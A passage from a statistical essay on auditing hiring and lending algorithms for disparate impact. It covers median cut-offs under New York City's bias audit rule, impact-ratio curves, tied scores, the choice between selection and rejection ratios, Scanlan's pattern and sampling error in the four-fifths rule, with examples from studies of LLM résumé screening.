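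These figures would pass every test in this section. If white men averaged above 31, the ratio of Black men's mean score to white men's would be over 0.99. If the scores were roughly normal, a gap of 1.4 percentage points at that cut-off would imply a d of about 0.04, far below the lenders' 0.30. Even the selection rates meet the four-fifths rule, since the ratio for Black men compared with Black women is roughly 0.92. However, for every 10,000 Black male applicants, about 140 fewer would be hired than if they had been white, and whether that effect is small depends on how many people the model screens.

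In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview, yes or no. GPT-3.5, an older model, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

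The study also found that GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, although it had given women higher scores in An and colleagues' experiment. The résumés and instructions differed too, so the switch from scores to yes/no answers may not explain the reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a model's average scores predict its recommendations. *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) gives another reason, reporting that a model may change a résumé's score without changing its recommendation to shortlist the candidate.

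A small gap in points can also occur because a model gives almost everyone the same score. *Beyond the Name* (2026) estimates that any common effect of ethnicity on résumé scores is below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale, but also finds that the scores compress the differences between candidates. If the standard deviation were one point, a gap of 0.13 points would be a d of 0.13, more than three times the value implied by An and colleagues' results. Readers cannot make this comparison when a study reports only the raw gap.

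Average gaps may also hide penalties that fall on only some members of a group. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on invented freelancer profiles with different skills, experience, reputations and names. It found little or no average penalty for women or for people with Arabic-sounding names. But minority candidates lost more points than others when they had a weaker reputation or only some of the required skills. If the cut-off falls among these weaker candidates, the average gap understates the difference in pass rates between groups.

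*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in written assessments. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of 1,073 résumés, with only the applicant's name changing between versions. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average positivity of the summaries differed by no more than about 0.01 between race and gender groups. The sentence that judged the candidate's fit for the job varied more, mostly at the extremes. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name shifted decisions in both directions, and no group was consistently worse off. Such shifts cancel out in an average, but an applicant can still lose a job because of their name.

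## Cut-offs: counting who scores above the median

The median rule removes one weakness of averages. If a vendor adds 100 points to every score, the median also rises by 100, and the same people score above it. Any change that keeps candidates in the same order leaves every scoring rate unchanged. However, the rule's cut-off selects half the sample, and an employer may select far fewer people. The impact ratio can be very different at the employer's own cut-off.

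### From scores to two classes

The auditor divides the ten applicants into those who score above the median of 48 and everyone else. Three of the five women (49, 52 and 58) and two of the five men (63 and 75) are in the upper group, so the scoring rate is 60% for women and 40% for men. The impact ratio is 1.00 for women and 0.67 for men.

Women have no advantage at a cut-off of 50, and none of them passes at 60, yet a reader of that audit would probably conclude that the model favours women.

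### The impact-ratio curve

An impact-ratio curve shows the impact ratio at every possible cut-off. Filippi and colleagues plot it against p, the share of candidates that the employer rejects. If Q(p) is the score at quantile p, the ratio for group i is

P(score ≥ Q(p) | group i) / the highest value of P(score ≥ Q(p) | group j) among all groups j.

To draw the curve, an auditor takes each possible share p of people to reject, finds the score that rejects that share, works out what percentage of each group passes, and divides by the highest percentage. The curve starts at 1, because everyone passes when p is zero, and the researchers draw it down to zero at p = 1, where nobody does. If every group has the same distribution of scores, the curve stays flat at 1 in between. The ratio under the median rule is the curve's height at p = 0.5.

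The curve for the ten applicants is jagged. If the employer selects only the top one or two, all are men and the women's ratio is zero. The women's ratio rises to 0.50 with three selected and 1.00 with four. With five selected, the median rule's cut-off, the women move ahead and the men's ratio is 0.67. It falls to 0.50 with six. Interviewing one more or one fewer applicant can therefore change both the size of the disparity and the group it affects.

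### Groups A and B along the curve

In a large population the curve is smooth. For groups A and B, with means of 50 and 48 and a standard deviation of 10, it falls steadily as the employer becomes more selective.

| Share of all applicants selected | Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.1 | 91.7% | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 75% | 42.2 | 78.2% | 71.8% | 0.92 |
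| 50% (median) | 49.0 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| 25% | 55.8 | 28.2% | 21.8% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 61.9 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 65.5 | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 72.4 | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

With the cut-off at the median, the ratio of 0.85 meets the four-fifths rule, but it drops below 0.8 once the employer selects fewer than about a third of applicants. If 1,000 people from each group apply and the employer selects the 20 highest scorers, about 13 of them will come from A and 7 from B.

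The two-point gap in scores is the same at every cut-off, but the number of people in each group near the cut-off changes. A's lead in selection rate is largest at the median, at 8 percentage points, and shrinks to half a percentage point for the top 1%. The selection rates shrink faster than the lead, so the ratio between the two groups' rates becomes more unequal.

This is partly a result of using ratios. Fred Oswald of Rice University told DCWP that the four-fifths rule is easier to break at low selection rates. Rates of 1.5% and 2% break it, although they are only half a percentage point apart, while rates of 76% and 95% satisfy it. Still, the relative chance is what matters to someone who wants one of a few interviews. With a cut-off at the top 1%, a member of A is 1.7 times as likely to get an interview as a member of B.

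The usefulness of the median figure depends on how selective employers are. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, told DCWP in January 2023 that users of candidates' scores rarely select everyone above the median and more often set a higher threshold, such as the 90th percentile. It asked for impact ratios at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, arguing that an auditor can easily calculate them from the same data. For A and B, these would be 0.85, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.66, and only the first would meet the four-fifths rule.

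NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP in an argument about delays that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in its 2022 fiscal year. If each position went to one person, it hired about 3.5% of its applicants. At a cut-off that strict, B's ratio would be 0.64.

However, many employers use a model only for a first screening, which can be much looser. In the department's résumé-screening example, 1,222 of 2,571 applicants (48%) move forward, so the median would be a good stand-in for that cut-off. It would be less informative about the final hires, because a disparity can build up over several stages. In an example from Credo AI, a model and the people who use it each have an impact ratio of 0.81, which meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.66.

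### How large a gap the median rule tolerates

If two groups are the same size and nobody's score equals the median, their scoring rates add up to 100%, so an impact ratio of 0.8 requires rates of 55.6% and 44.4%. On a bell curve, 55.6% of people score above a point 0.14 standard deviations below the mean. When both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the combined median is halfway between their means, so the means must be about 0.28 standard deviations apart to produce these rates. The impact ratio falls below 0.8 only when this gap, d, is larger than that.

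For two bell curves of equal width, the median rule combined with the four-fifths benchmark allows a gap between averages of up to about 0.28 standard deviations (d = 0.28). Relman Colfax used a similar threshold, 0.30, for interest rates in its review of Upstart, so the median rule is about as strict as a test that many lenders already apply to averages. Both tests allow a gap that has a large effect near the top: if d is 0.28, the impact ratio is 0.80 at the median, but 0.61 for the top 10% and 0.47 for the top 1%.

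The limit also shifts with the mix of applicants, because the overall median lies closer to the larger group's. The ratio falls below 0.8 once d passes 0.25 if the lower-scoring group is a tiny part of the sample, or 0.32 if the higher-scoring group is. A model with a d of 0.28 could therefore pass at one employer and fail at another, even if each group's scores are distributed the same way at both.

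### Equal medians and unequal spreads

With A and B, the median ratio at least shows which group is disadvantaged. If two groups differ in spread, it may show no disparity. Suppose both have a mean and median of 50, but one has a standard deviation of 6 and the other 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the median ratio is 1.00. If the employer selects the top 10%, the cut-off is about 62.7. About 1.7% of the narrow group scores above it, compared with 18.3% of the wide group, a ratio of just under 0.10.

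At a cut-off that 80% of all applicants pass, the wide group has the lower pass rate, with a ratio of 0.79. The curve therefore dips slightly below 1 for the wide group at low cut-offs, reaches 1 only at the median, and falls far below 1 for the other group at high cut-offs.

This pair and the earlier one with standard deviations of 8 and 12 come from the first of three synthetic cases that Filippi and colleagues use to test the rule. They give the groups standard deviations of 10 − δ and 10 + δ and raise δ from 0 to 9. The median ratio is 1.00 for every δ. When δ is 9, the standard deviations are 1 and 19, and almost nobody in the group with the smaller spread reaches the top 10%.

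In the second case, one group's scores form a single bell curve around 50, while the other group's scores are split between a cluster around 20 and another around 80. Both groups again have a mean and median of 50, so the ratio of means and the median ratio are both 1.00. If all three clusters have a standard deviation of 10, a cut-off of 65 selects about 7% of the first group and 47% of the split group, which gives the first group an impact ratio of 0.14. A cut-off of 35 selects 93% of the first group and 53% of the split group, which gives the split group an impact ratio of 0.57. Holistic AI offers a similar example in which men score around 50 and women around 25 or 75, so an employer who took the top 20% would choose almost only women.

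In the third case, the lower halves of both groups score around 30, while the upper halves score around 70 in one group and 80 in the other. The median falls in the gap between the lower and upper clusters, so about half of each group scores above it and the ratio is close to 1, even though the groups' scores above the median differ by about 10 points.

Real scores are rarely this extreme, and the researchers present these cases as a proof of principle. But clusters are plausible if a model relies heavily on one yes/no feature, such as whether the applicant has a licence.

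### Ten models and 77,460 candidates

The recruitment data on 77,460 candidates show how often the median rule misleads under ordinary conditions. For each of the 20 combinations of ten models and two characteristics, sex and ethnicity, Filippi and colleagues calculated the impact ratio at the median and at the company's cut-off of 50. They then checked whether both ratios were on the same side of 0.8 for every group.

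They expected little difference, because the median and the company's cut-off would have been the same number if the scores had been symmetrical around 50. But the two gave different results in 4 of the 20 settings, all of them comparisons by ethnicity. In three, the median rule hid a disparity that the company's cut-off produced, and in the fourth it showed one that the cut-off did not produce.

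| Model | Group | Ratio of means | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's cut-off | Error of the median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | False reassurance |
| 2 | Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | False alarm |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | False reassurance |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | False reassurance |

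The first disagreement arises only because 0.800 and 0.786, which describe nearly the same disparity, fall on either side of the benchmark. In the other three, the ratios differ by more than 0.10. Two of those three concern candidates of two or more ethnicities, and the results tables don't give group sizes, so chance may have contributed.

The median was still better than the ratio of means, which stayed above 0.8 in all four settings. Under model 3, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.697 at the company's cut-off. The median rule detected this disparity, with a ratio of 0.719, but the ratio of means was 0.841.

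The median ratio gives a false alarm for Asian candidates at a cut-off of 50, but it may be less misleading for employers with other cut-offs. According to one of the whole-curve measures that the paper proposes, their ratio under model 2 is at least 0.8 at only half of all possible cut-offs. The ratio is 1 at the lowest cut-off and 0.799 at the median, which suggests that the low ratios are at the stricter cut-offs. If another company used the same model and interviewed only the top tenth of applicants, the median ratio would probably be closer to its actual ratio than the one at a cut-off of 50.

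In the other 16 settings, including all ten comparisons by sex, the two cut-offs led to the same verdict. This is reasonable evidence that the median rule works when an employer's cut-off is near the middle. It is weak evidence about stricter employers, whose cut-offs the comparison did not include. All ten models also came from one company, so 4 in 20 is not an estimate of how often the rule fails in general.

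The researchers had a commercial interest in the question. Their employer, Holistic AI, lists a "NYC Bias Audit" among its services and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that it had assured more than 100 corporate AI projects. It would have more to sell if regulators wanted more than one simple ratio. The recruitment results are hard to verify because the paper doesn't name the company they came from, but readers can check the synthetic cases in a spreadsheet.

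### Tied scores

On a scale with few possible scores, many people may share the median. The city's count excludes them, but Filippi and colleagues' count includes them, which can change the result completely.

Suppose a model gives groups A and B whole-number scores from 1 to 5. In A, 25% score 4 or 5, 65% score 3 and 10% score lower. In B, 15% score 4 or 5, 65% score 3 and 20% score lower. The median is 3. The city's definition counts only scores above the median, so the scoring rates are 25% and 15%, and B's impact ratio is 0.60. The researchers' definition also counts scores equal to the median, so the rates are 90% and 80%, and the ratio is 0.89. An auditor who uses "≥" instead of ">" would therefore report a ratio above four-fifths instead of one below it.

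The strict count puts 20% of the sample in the upper group and the looser one puts 85% there, so neither splits the sample in half. They are two different points on the impact-ratio curve. The strict count suits an employer who interviews only people with a 4 or 5, and the looser one suits an employer who rejects only people with a 1 or 2.

If 60% of the sample gets the top score of 5, the median is 5 and nobody can score above it. Every scoring rate is then zero, and the impact ratio is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Counting people at or above the median avoids this but fails when most scores are at the bottom of the scale. If 60% of people score 1, the median is 1, so everyone is counted and every group gets a perfect ratio of 1.00. The final rule doesn't specify how auditors should handle ties.

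Ties can occur even on a 100-point scale, because a model may give most people one of a handful of scores. Readers can check a published audit for ties by adding up how many people scored above the median. Without ties, the total is half the sample. In the department's "culture fit" example, it is 50 men and 34 women, or 84 of 168 people. If the total is only 20% of the sample, many people must have received the median score, and the ratio describes a cut-off that only the top 20% pass, rather than the top half.

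### What schools learned from pass marks

American education officials have long summarised test scores by counting the students above a pass mark. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law signed in 2002, schools were judged largely by the share of students in each group who were "proficient", and each state decided what proficient meant. Researchers soon found that the choice of pass mark affected both the size of the gaps between groups and whether those gaps seemed to grow or shrink over time.

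Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, explains why. A cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the percentage of people who score at or below each point on the scale. The vertical distance between two groups' CDF curves is the difference in pass rates at a given cut-off score. The horizontal distance is the difference in scores between people at the same percentile of their own groups. For groups A and B, the horizontal distance is 2 points everywhere, but the vertical distance is 8 percentage points at a score of 49 and about 3.5 at a score of 62.

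The difference matters most when scores change over time. Suppose both groups gain five points on a test, so the gap between their scores stays the same.

| Pass mark | Pass rates before (A, B) | Gap before | Pass rates after (A, B) | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69%, 62% | 7 points | 84%, 79% | 5 points |
| 60 | 16%, 12% | 4 points | 31%, 24% | 7 points |

A state with the easier pass mark would report that the gap is closing, and a state with the harder one would report that it is growing. The gap in scores and the gap in pass rates can even move in opposite directions. If B gained 5.5 points and A gained 5, the gap in scores would shrink from 2 points to 1.5, but at a pass mark of 60 the gap in pass rates would grow from 4 percentage points to 5. Holland shows this kind of contradiction with a similar model of small shifts and illustrates it with data from the National Assessment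 of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme.

Olson (2002), in *Testing Experts Develop New Method of Presenting Achievement-Gap Data*, reports results from one state's fourth-grade mathematics tests. In 1996, more than half of the students from low-income families scored below the "basic" level, compared with about 23% of other students. By 2000, the figures were about 40% and 15%. The gap at that cut-off had therefore barely changed, from more than 27 percentage points to about 25. But at the 30th percentile, low-income students were 26 points behind on the test's scale in 1996 and 20 points behind in 2000, a reduction of almost a quarter.

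The Education Trust's *Breaking the Glass Ceiling of Achievement* (2013) found that national gaps between groups of students had narrowed at the below-basic level but widened at the advanced level. Someone who saw only the first result would have thought the gaps were shrinking. The advanced level is the closer comparison for employers who hire from the top of a distribution.

A report described in Education Week (2009) tracked 579 trends in the gaps between groups. Gaps in raw scores narrowed in 59% of them and widened in 37%. The report warned that a gap can look wider or narrower depending on where a state sets its pass mark, and that pass rates do not measure performance above or below that mark. *The problem with “proficiency”* (Ho, 2008) similarly argues that the percentage of students rated proficient gives an unrepresentative picture of trends and gaps, and that other data are needed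 to correct it.

New York's cut-off avoids one of these problems because it moves with the sample. If both groups gain five points, the median also rises by five, and B's impact ratio stays at 0.85. With a fixed cut-off of 50, the ratio would rise from 0.84 to 0.89 even though the gap in scores had not changed. A moving cut-off helps in a yearly audit, because the whole pool of applicants may be stronger one year than the next. But the median is still only one point on the scale, so a gap that narrows there and widens at the top would look like an improvement.

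### The case for the median

The best argument for a median cut-off is that an auditor can calculate it without knowing how employers use the scores. A vendor may have hundreds of clients who use different cut-offs, change them for every vacancy, or set none because they weigh the score alongside an interview. If the rule required the cut-offs that employers use, the vendor would need to collect them from every client, and a single audit could no longer serve them all. Counting who scores above the median requires only each person's score and group.

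Outliers can also distort an average more than a median, and more people score above the median than above a stricter cut-off. In the "culture fit" example, 84 of the 168 applicants score above the median. The top 10% would be 17 people across 14 combined categories, and many categories would have one person or none. A ratio at that cut-off would be closer to what a selective employer does, but it would depend heavily on who happened to apply. Credo AI's request for the 95th percentile is therefore practical for a vendor with tens of thousands of records but not for a small employer.

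Finally, requiring the median as the cut-off prevents auditors from picking whichever cut-off gives the best ratios, as some would if they could choose. A vendor can still adjust the scores of people close to the median.

These arguments are strongest when no cut-off exists or nobody knows what it is. They are weaker for a company like the one in the recruitment study, which applied the same cut-off to everyone and had the records to show it. Filippi and colleagues argue that it is better for such a company to ignore the scores and compare the actual decisions. The city's rule may already allow for this, since a tool that scores applicants and passes on only those above 50 arguably both scores and selects. The department's examples don't make clear whether such a tool needs both calculations.

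## Ratios: how the choice of numerator changes the result

An impact ratio compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. An auditor could compare rejection rates instead and might reach the opposite conclusion. If an employer selects 90% of all applicants, including 91.74% of group A and 88.26% of group B, B's selection ratio is 0.96. The employer then rejects 8.26% of A and 11.74% of B, and dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives a rejection ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths benchmark, the employer would pass on selections but be flagged on rejections. If the employer selects only 10% of all applicants, the selection ratio is 0.70 and the rejection ratio is 0.96.

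The Uniform Guidelines and New York City's rule both count selections, while other fields usually count the bad outcome. For example, the US special-education rule, *Determining significant disproportionality* in the Code of Federal Regulations, compares the risk of a particular outcome for children of different racial groups.

### Dividing or subtracting

Subtracting one rate from the other avoids the choice of numerator, because a gap of 3.5 percentage points in selections is also a gap of 3.5 points in rejections. The odds ratio avoids it too. A group's odds are the number of people selected for each person rejected. With the cut-off at the median, A has 54 people selected for every 46 rejected, which gives odds of 1.17. B's odds are 0.85, so the odds ratio is 0.73. The table shows all four measures for A and B, whose mean scores are 0.2 standard deviations apart in every row.

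| Share of all applicants selected | Selection ratio | Rejection ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.5 points | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.70 | 3.5 points | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 8.0 points | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 3.5 points | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.5 points | 0.58 |

When the employer tightens selection from 50% to 1%, an auditor who subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's could report that the disparity has almost disappeared, while an auditor who divides one rate by the other could report that it has become severe.

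The odds ratio is the selection ratio multiplied by the rejection ratio, so it is always the lowest of the three. At the extremes it almost equals whichever ratio describes the rare outcome. It varies less than any other measure in the table, but many readers mistake it for a ratio of chances. At the median, members of B are 85% as likely to be selected as members of A, although the odds ratio is 0.73.

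### Scanlan's pattern

James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has written about this reversal since 1987. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) describes the general pattern. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to grow, and the relative difference in avoiding it tends to shrink.

When two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the lower-scoring group's share of the people with any given score falls steadily as the score rises. A very strict employer chooses only from the top of the scale, where that share is smallest, and a very lenient one rejects only people at the bottom, where it is largest.

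Between 1990 and 1998, the share of white American women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0%, and the share of Hispanic women rose from 45.2% to 60.2%. White women went from 1.17 to 1.13 times as likely as Hispanic women to be screened, while Hispanic women went from 1.16 to 1.24 times as likely as white women to go without screening. To address this problem, the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency that tracks these gaps, recommended that researchers always measure the adverse outcome. Scanlan objects that this makes the reports consistent without showing whether the groups' circumstances have become more alike.

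Another of Scanlan's examples has four imaginary employers who hire 20%, 40%, 70% and 80% of an advantaged group. For each employer, the disadvantaged group's scores are half a standard deviation lower. The employer who hires 20% looks the most biased by selection ratios and the least biased by rejection ratios. The employer who hires 70% looks the most biased by percentage-point difference and the least biased by odds ratio. Because the gap in scores is the same for all four, Scanlan concludes that none of these measures can rank the employers.

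Scanlan's preferred alternative is to calculate the gap between the underlying averages from the pass rates. If 54% of A and 46% of B pass, the cut-off is 0.1 standard deviations below A's mean and 0.1 above B's, so the means are 0.2 apart. With 10% selected, the cut-off is 1.19 standard deviations above A's mean and 1.39 above B's, which again gives a gap of 0.2.

This recovers d, the standardised mean difference, from pass rates alone, which is useful when an auditor has only decisions. It assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, which Scanlan acknowledges is rarely certain. An auditor who has the scores can calculate d directly and check the shapes of the distributions.

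### Lenders who loosen their standards

The pattern could put lenders in a difficult position. Suppose 1,000 people from A and 1,000 from B apply for a loan, and the lender lowers its cut-off to approve 90% of applicants instead of 50%.

| | Denied from A | Denied from B | Approval ratio for B | Denial ratio (A's rate / B's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lender | 460 | 540 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
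| Lenient lender | 83 | 117 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The lender goes from failing to passing under the 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax applied to Upstart's approvals, but it would go from passing to failing if an examiner applied the four-fifths benchmark to denials.

Under the looser standard, B's share of approved applicants rises from 46% to 49%, but its share of denied applicants also rises, from 54% to almost 59%. Of the 800 people newly approved, 423 are from B, or 53%. That is more than B's 46% share of the people already approved and less than its 54% share of the people previously denied, so adding these 800 to the approved group and removing them from the denied group raises B's share of both.

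Scanlan raised this problem with the Supreme Court in the 2014 *Brief of James P. Scanlan as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*. He argued that, since at least 1994, federal agencies had encouraged lenders to relax their standards to reduce racial disparities, while judging them mainly by relative differences in denials. A lender that complied would therefore have become more likely to be sued. *Disparate Impact Regulators Need a Lesson in Statistics* makes a similar point about the government's $335 million settlement with the mortgage lender Countrywide. The complaint criticised practices that put more borrowers into expensive subprime loans, but making fewer of those loans would tend to increase the relative difference in who received them.

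The arithmetic is right for groups like A and B, but the claim about lawsuits also depends on which rate examiners use. The federal guidelines quoted in the brief mention disparities in "approval/denial rates", which allows either. An examiner who compared approval rates would have favored the lenient lender. Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact in lending, so lenders now face the choice of rate mainly in their own reviews and in private lawsuits.

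The choice of numerator also affects the search for a fairer alternative. Under US law, even a justified practice can be unlawful if another would serve the employer equally well with less disparate impact. The Federalist Society's *Is the Disparate Impact Doctrine Unconstitutionally Vague?* argues that accepted methods will often disagree about whether a change reduces the impact. Lowering a test's pass mark, a common remedy in employment cases, improves the selection ratio but worsens the rejection ratio.

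### When the pattern holds

*Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* (Thomas and Hettmansperger, 2017) proves that the pattern holds at every cut-off if the lower-scoring group's share of the people at each score never increases as the score rises. Two bell curves of equal width meet this condition, as do many other pairs of curves that are identical except that one is shifted along the scale. In the paper's example of SAT reading scores, white and Black students' averages differ by about 100 points, their spreads are almost the same, and the pattern holds from 400 to 700.

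When two groups' scores differ even slightly in spread, a stricter cut-off can shrink the disparity in selection rates and then reverse it. In one example, the lower group's mean is 0.1 standard deviations below the higher group's, but its spread is 10% wider. At a cut-off that half of the higher group passes, the ratio of the lower group's selection rate to the higher group's is 0.93. At a stricter cut-off, about 16% of each group passes and the ratio is 1.00. Beyond that point, the lower group has the higher selection rate.

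Thomas and Hettmansperger think the pattern deserves more attention, but they criticise Scanlan for applying it to arrests and school discipline, where nobody has shown that there is anything like a test score with a fixed cut-off. The pattern may still appear there. Schield's *Statistical Literacy* describes how the public schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, narrowed their grounds for suspension. Suspension rates fell by 37% for Black students and 44% for white students, and the ratio between them reportedly rose from 6.2 to 7.6. Those cuts would imply a ratio of about 7.0, so one of the figures must be wrong, but the ratio rose in either case. We cannot tell from the ratio whether the rise came from the pattern or from the way teachers applied the new rules.

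In broader health data, *Variations in relative health inequalities* found that the size of relative inequalities was associated with how common death and illness were. The correlation for mortality was only moderate, and the association was weaker where rates were low.

### Does this discredit ratio tests?

Scanlan's argument is strongest against using ratios to compare the causes of disparities. If two employers select different shares of their applicants, the one with the lower ratio does not necessarily have the more biased model.

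However, *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a study of how algorithms allocate scarce resources, treats the growth of relative disparity under scarcity as a harm in itself. One of its simulations uses two bell curves whose means are half a standard deviation apart, the same gap as in Scanlan's examples. The paper checks that the growth in the ratios doesn't come from unstable division by tiny numbers. This addresses noise but not Scanlan's point, because the ratio would grow with scarcity even if the rates were measured perfectly. The disagreement is about what the ratio is for, since someone who wants one of a few places cares about their relative chance, whatever the cause.

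Regulators can also use a ratio to decide where to investigate. In the Federal Register (2016), commenters objected that numbers cannot show why some racial groups are over-represented in special education. The US Education Department agreed, but said that a high ratio was a first step, after which school districts would have to find and address the causes. However, a ratio may send investigators to the wrong places. If regulators apply one threshold to selection ratios everywhere, they will examine strict employers more often than lenient ones with the same gap in scores.

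*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021), a paper on medical statistics, suggests considering the ratios for both outcomes and looking further if they disagree. This takes an auditor almost no extra work, since the rejection rate is 100% minus the selection rate.

New York City's rule for scoring tools largely avoids the problem, because half the sample counts as "selected" in every audit unless many scores are tied. The selection and rejection ratios are then identical for two groups of equal size. The problem remains for tools that select people, because one audit may cover an employer who advances 5% of applicants and another an employer who advances 80%.

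### Dividing by the highest group

The city's choice of the highest rate as the denominator also affects the result. No ratio should exceed 1 under this method, although some published audits report ratios that do. In the "culture fit" example in New York City's *Bias Audit* rule, the 28 Hispanic applicants have the highest scoring rate of any race/ethnicity group. The table compares the city's method with dividing by the rate for the whole sample and with dividing by the rate for White applicants, as fair-lending reviewers often do.

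| Category (number of people) | Scoring rate | Divided by the highest rate | Divided by the whole sample's rate | Divided by the White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic (28) | 64% | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.71 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander (8) | 63% | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Native American or Alaska Native (16) | 63% | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Black (32) | 50% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Two or more races (20) | 50% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
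| Asian (24) | 42% | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| White (40) | 38% | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Under the city's method, four categories have ratios below 0.8. One does if the auditor divides by the whole sample's rate, and none do if the auditor divides by the White rate. Black applicants have the same rate as the whole sample, but their ratio under the city's method is 0.78.

The advantage of dividing by the highest rate is that nobody has to decide in advance which group the model favours. A reviewer who always divided by the White rate would miss that White applicants do worst here. But this method compares every other category with a single one, and a small category can easily have the highest rate by chance. Adding another category can raise the highest rate but never lower it, so an audit with more categories tends to show lower ratios.

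### Why scoring rates average 50%

If no scores tie at the median, the groups' scoring rates, weighted by group size, must average 50%, so one group's rate can rise only if another's falls.

Suppose the vendor of the "culture fit" tool changes the model so that five more men score above the old median, while every woman's score stays the same. The median rises, and five people who were just above the old one fall below the new one. If all five are women, the top half now has 55 men and 29 women instead of 50 and 34, and the women's impact ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.64. With a cut-off fixed at the old median, all 34 women would have stayed above it, and their ratio would have fallen only to 0.75.

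The constraint also limits how low a large group's ratio can fall. If a group makes up 90% of the sample, its scoring rate must be between 44% and 56%, because the other 10% can fill at most a fifth of the places in the top half. Its impact ratio therefore can't fall below 0.44, while the small group's can fall to zero.

The average rate can differ from 50% when some people have no group label. The city's rule requires auditors to find the median of the "full sample of applicants", which, read literally, includes people of unknown sex or race/ethnicity, but it leaves those people out of the rates. In the "culture fit" example, the full sample would be 183 people, 168 with labels and 15 without, and 91 of them would score above the median. If all 15 unlabelled people scored above it, only 76 of the 168 labelled people would, an average rate of 45%. If none of the 15 did, the average would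 be 54%.

The department's published rates average exactly 50%, which could be because its auditor left the 15 people out of the median or because seven of them scored above it. A reader who finds an average of 46% in a real audit therefore can't tell whether many applicants tied at the median or the unlabelled applicants scored unusually well.

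## Samples: chance differences in small groups and hidden ones in pooled jobs

Every rate in an audit comes from a sample of applicants, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. Suppose a model gives men and women the same 50% chance of selection. It could easily select 17 of 30 men and 13 of 30 women. The women's impact ratio would be 0.76, a false alarm caused by chance.

### How often chance breaks the four-fifths rule

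The table shows roughly how often one group's rate falls below four-fifths of the other's when the model treats both groups identically.

| People in each group | True selection rate of 50% | True selection rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38% | 78% |
| 100 | 12% | 60% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 1,000 | Almost never | 10% |

In a group of 30 people with a true rate of 50%, the observed rate is typically off by about 9 percentage points. Quadrupling the group size halves this error. The four-fifths rule is much less reliable for selective employers because the ratio depends on the few people they select. An employer who selects 10% of applicants from a pool of 100 men and 100 women expects to choose ten of each. Choosing 11 men and 8 women gives a ratio of 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

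A large total doesn't help much if one group is small. Suppose 200 people apply, 24 of them from a minority group, and everyone has a 30% chance of selection. The ratio of the minority group's selection rate to that of the other applicants will still fall below 0.8 roughly a quarter of the time.

Soon after the rule appeared, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* calculated that it would often flag employers who gave every group the same chance and miss many who did not. The EEOCC was the council that coordinated the federal agencies. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, worked out the exact probabilities of both errors when an employer fixes the number of hires in advance.

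The same caution applies to tests of AI systems. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, reports 34 impact ratios, one of them below 0.8. In that case, an Anthropic Sonnet model selected 50.0% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The paper treats this as a reason to look further, not a finding of adverse impact, because it rests on 24 invented profiles and the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error. A separate test based on random reshuffling pointed the same way, which makes the result more credible than the ratio alone.

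### What a significance test adds

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex. The other has ten of each, and hires three men and two women. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still have been 0.67, but men would have been the disadvantaged group.

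A significance test takes the size of the groups into account. The usual test for two selection rates calculates

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and p is the rate for both groups together. If the groups really have the same chance of selection, z will be between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so analysts usually call a value outside that range significant.

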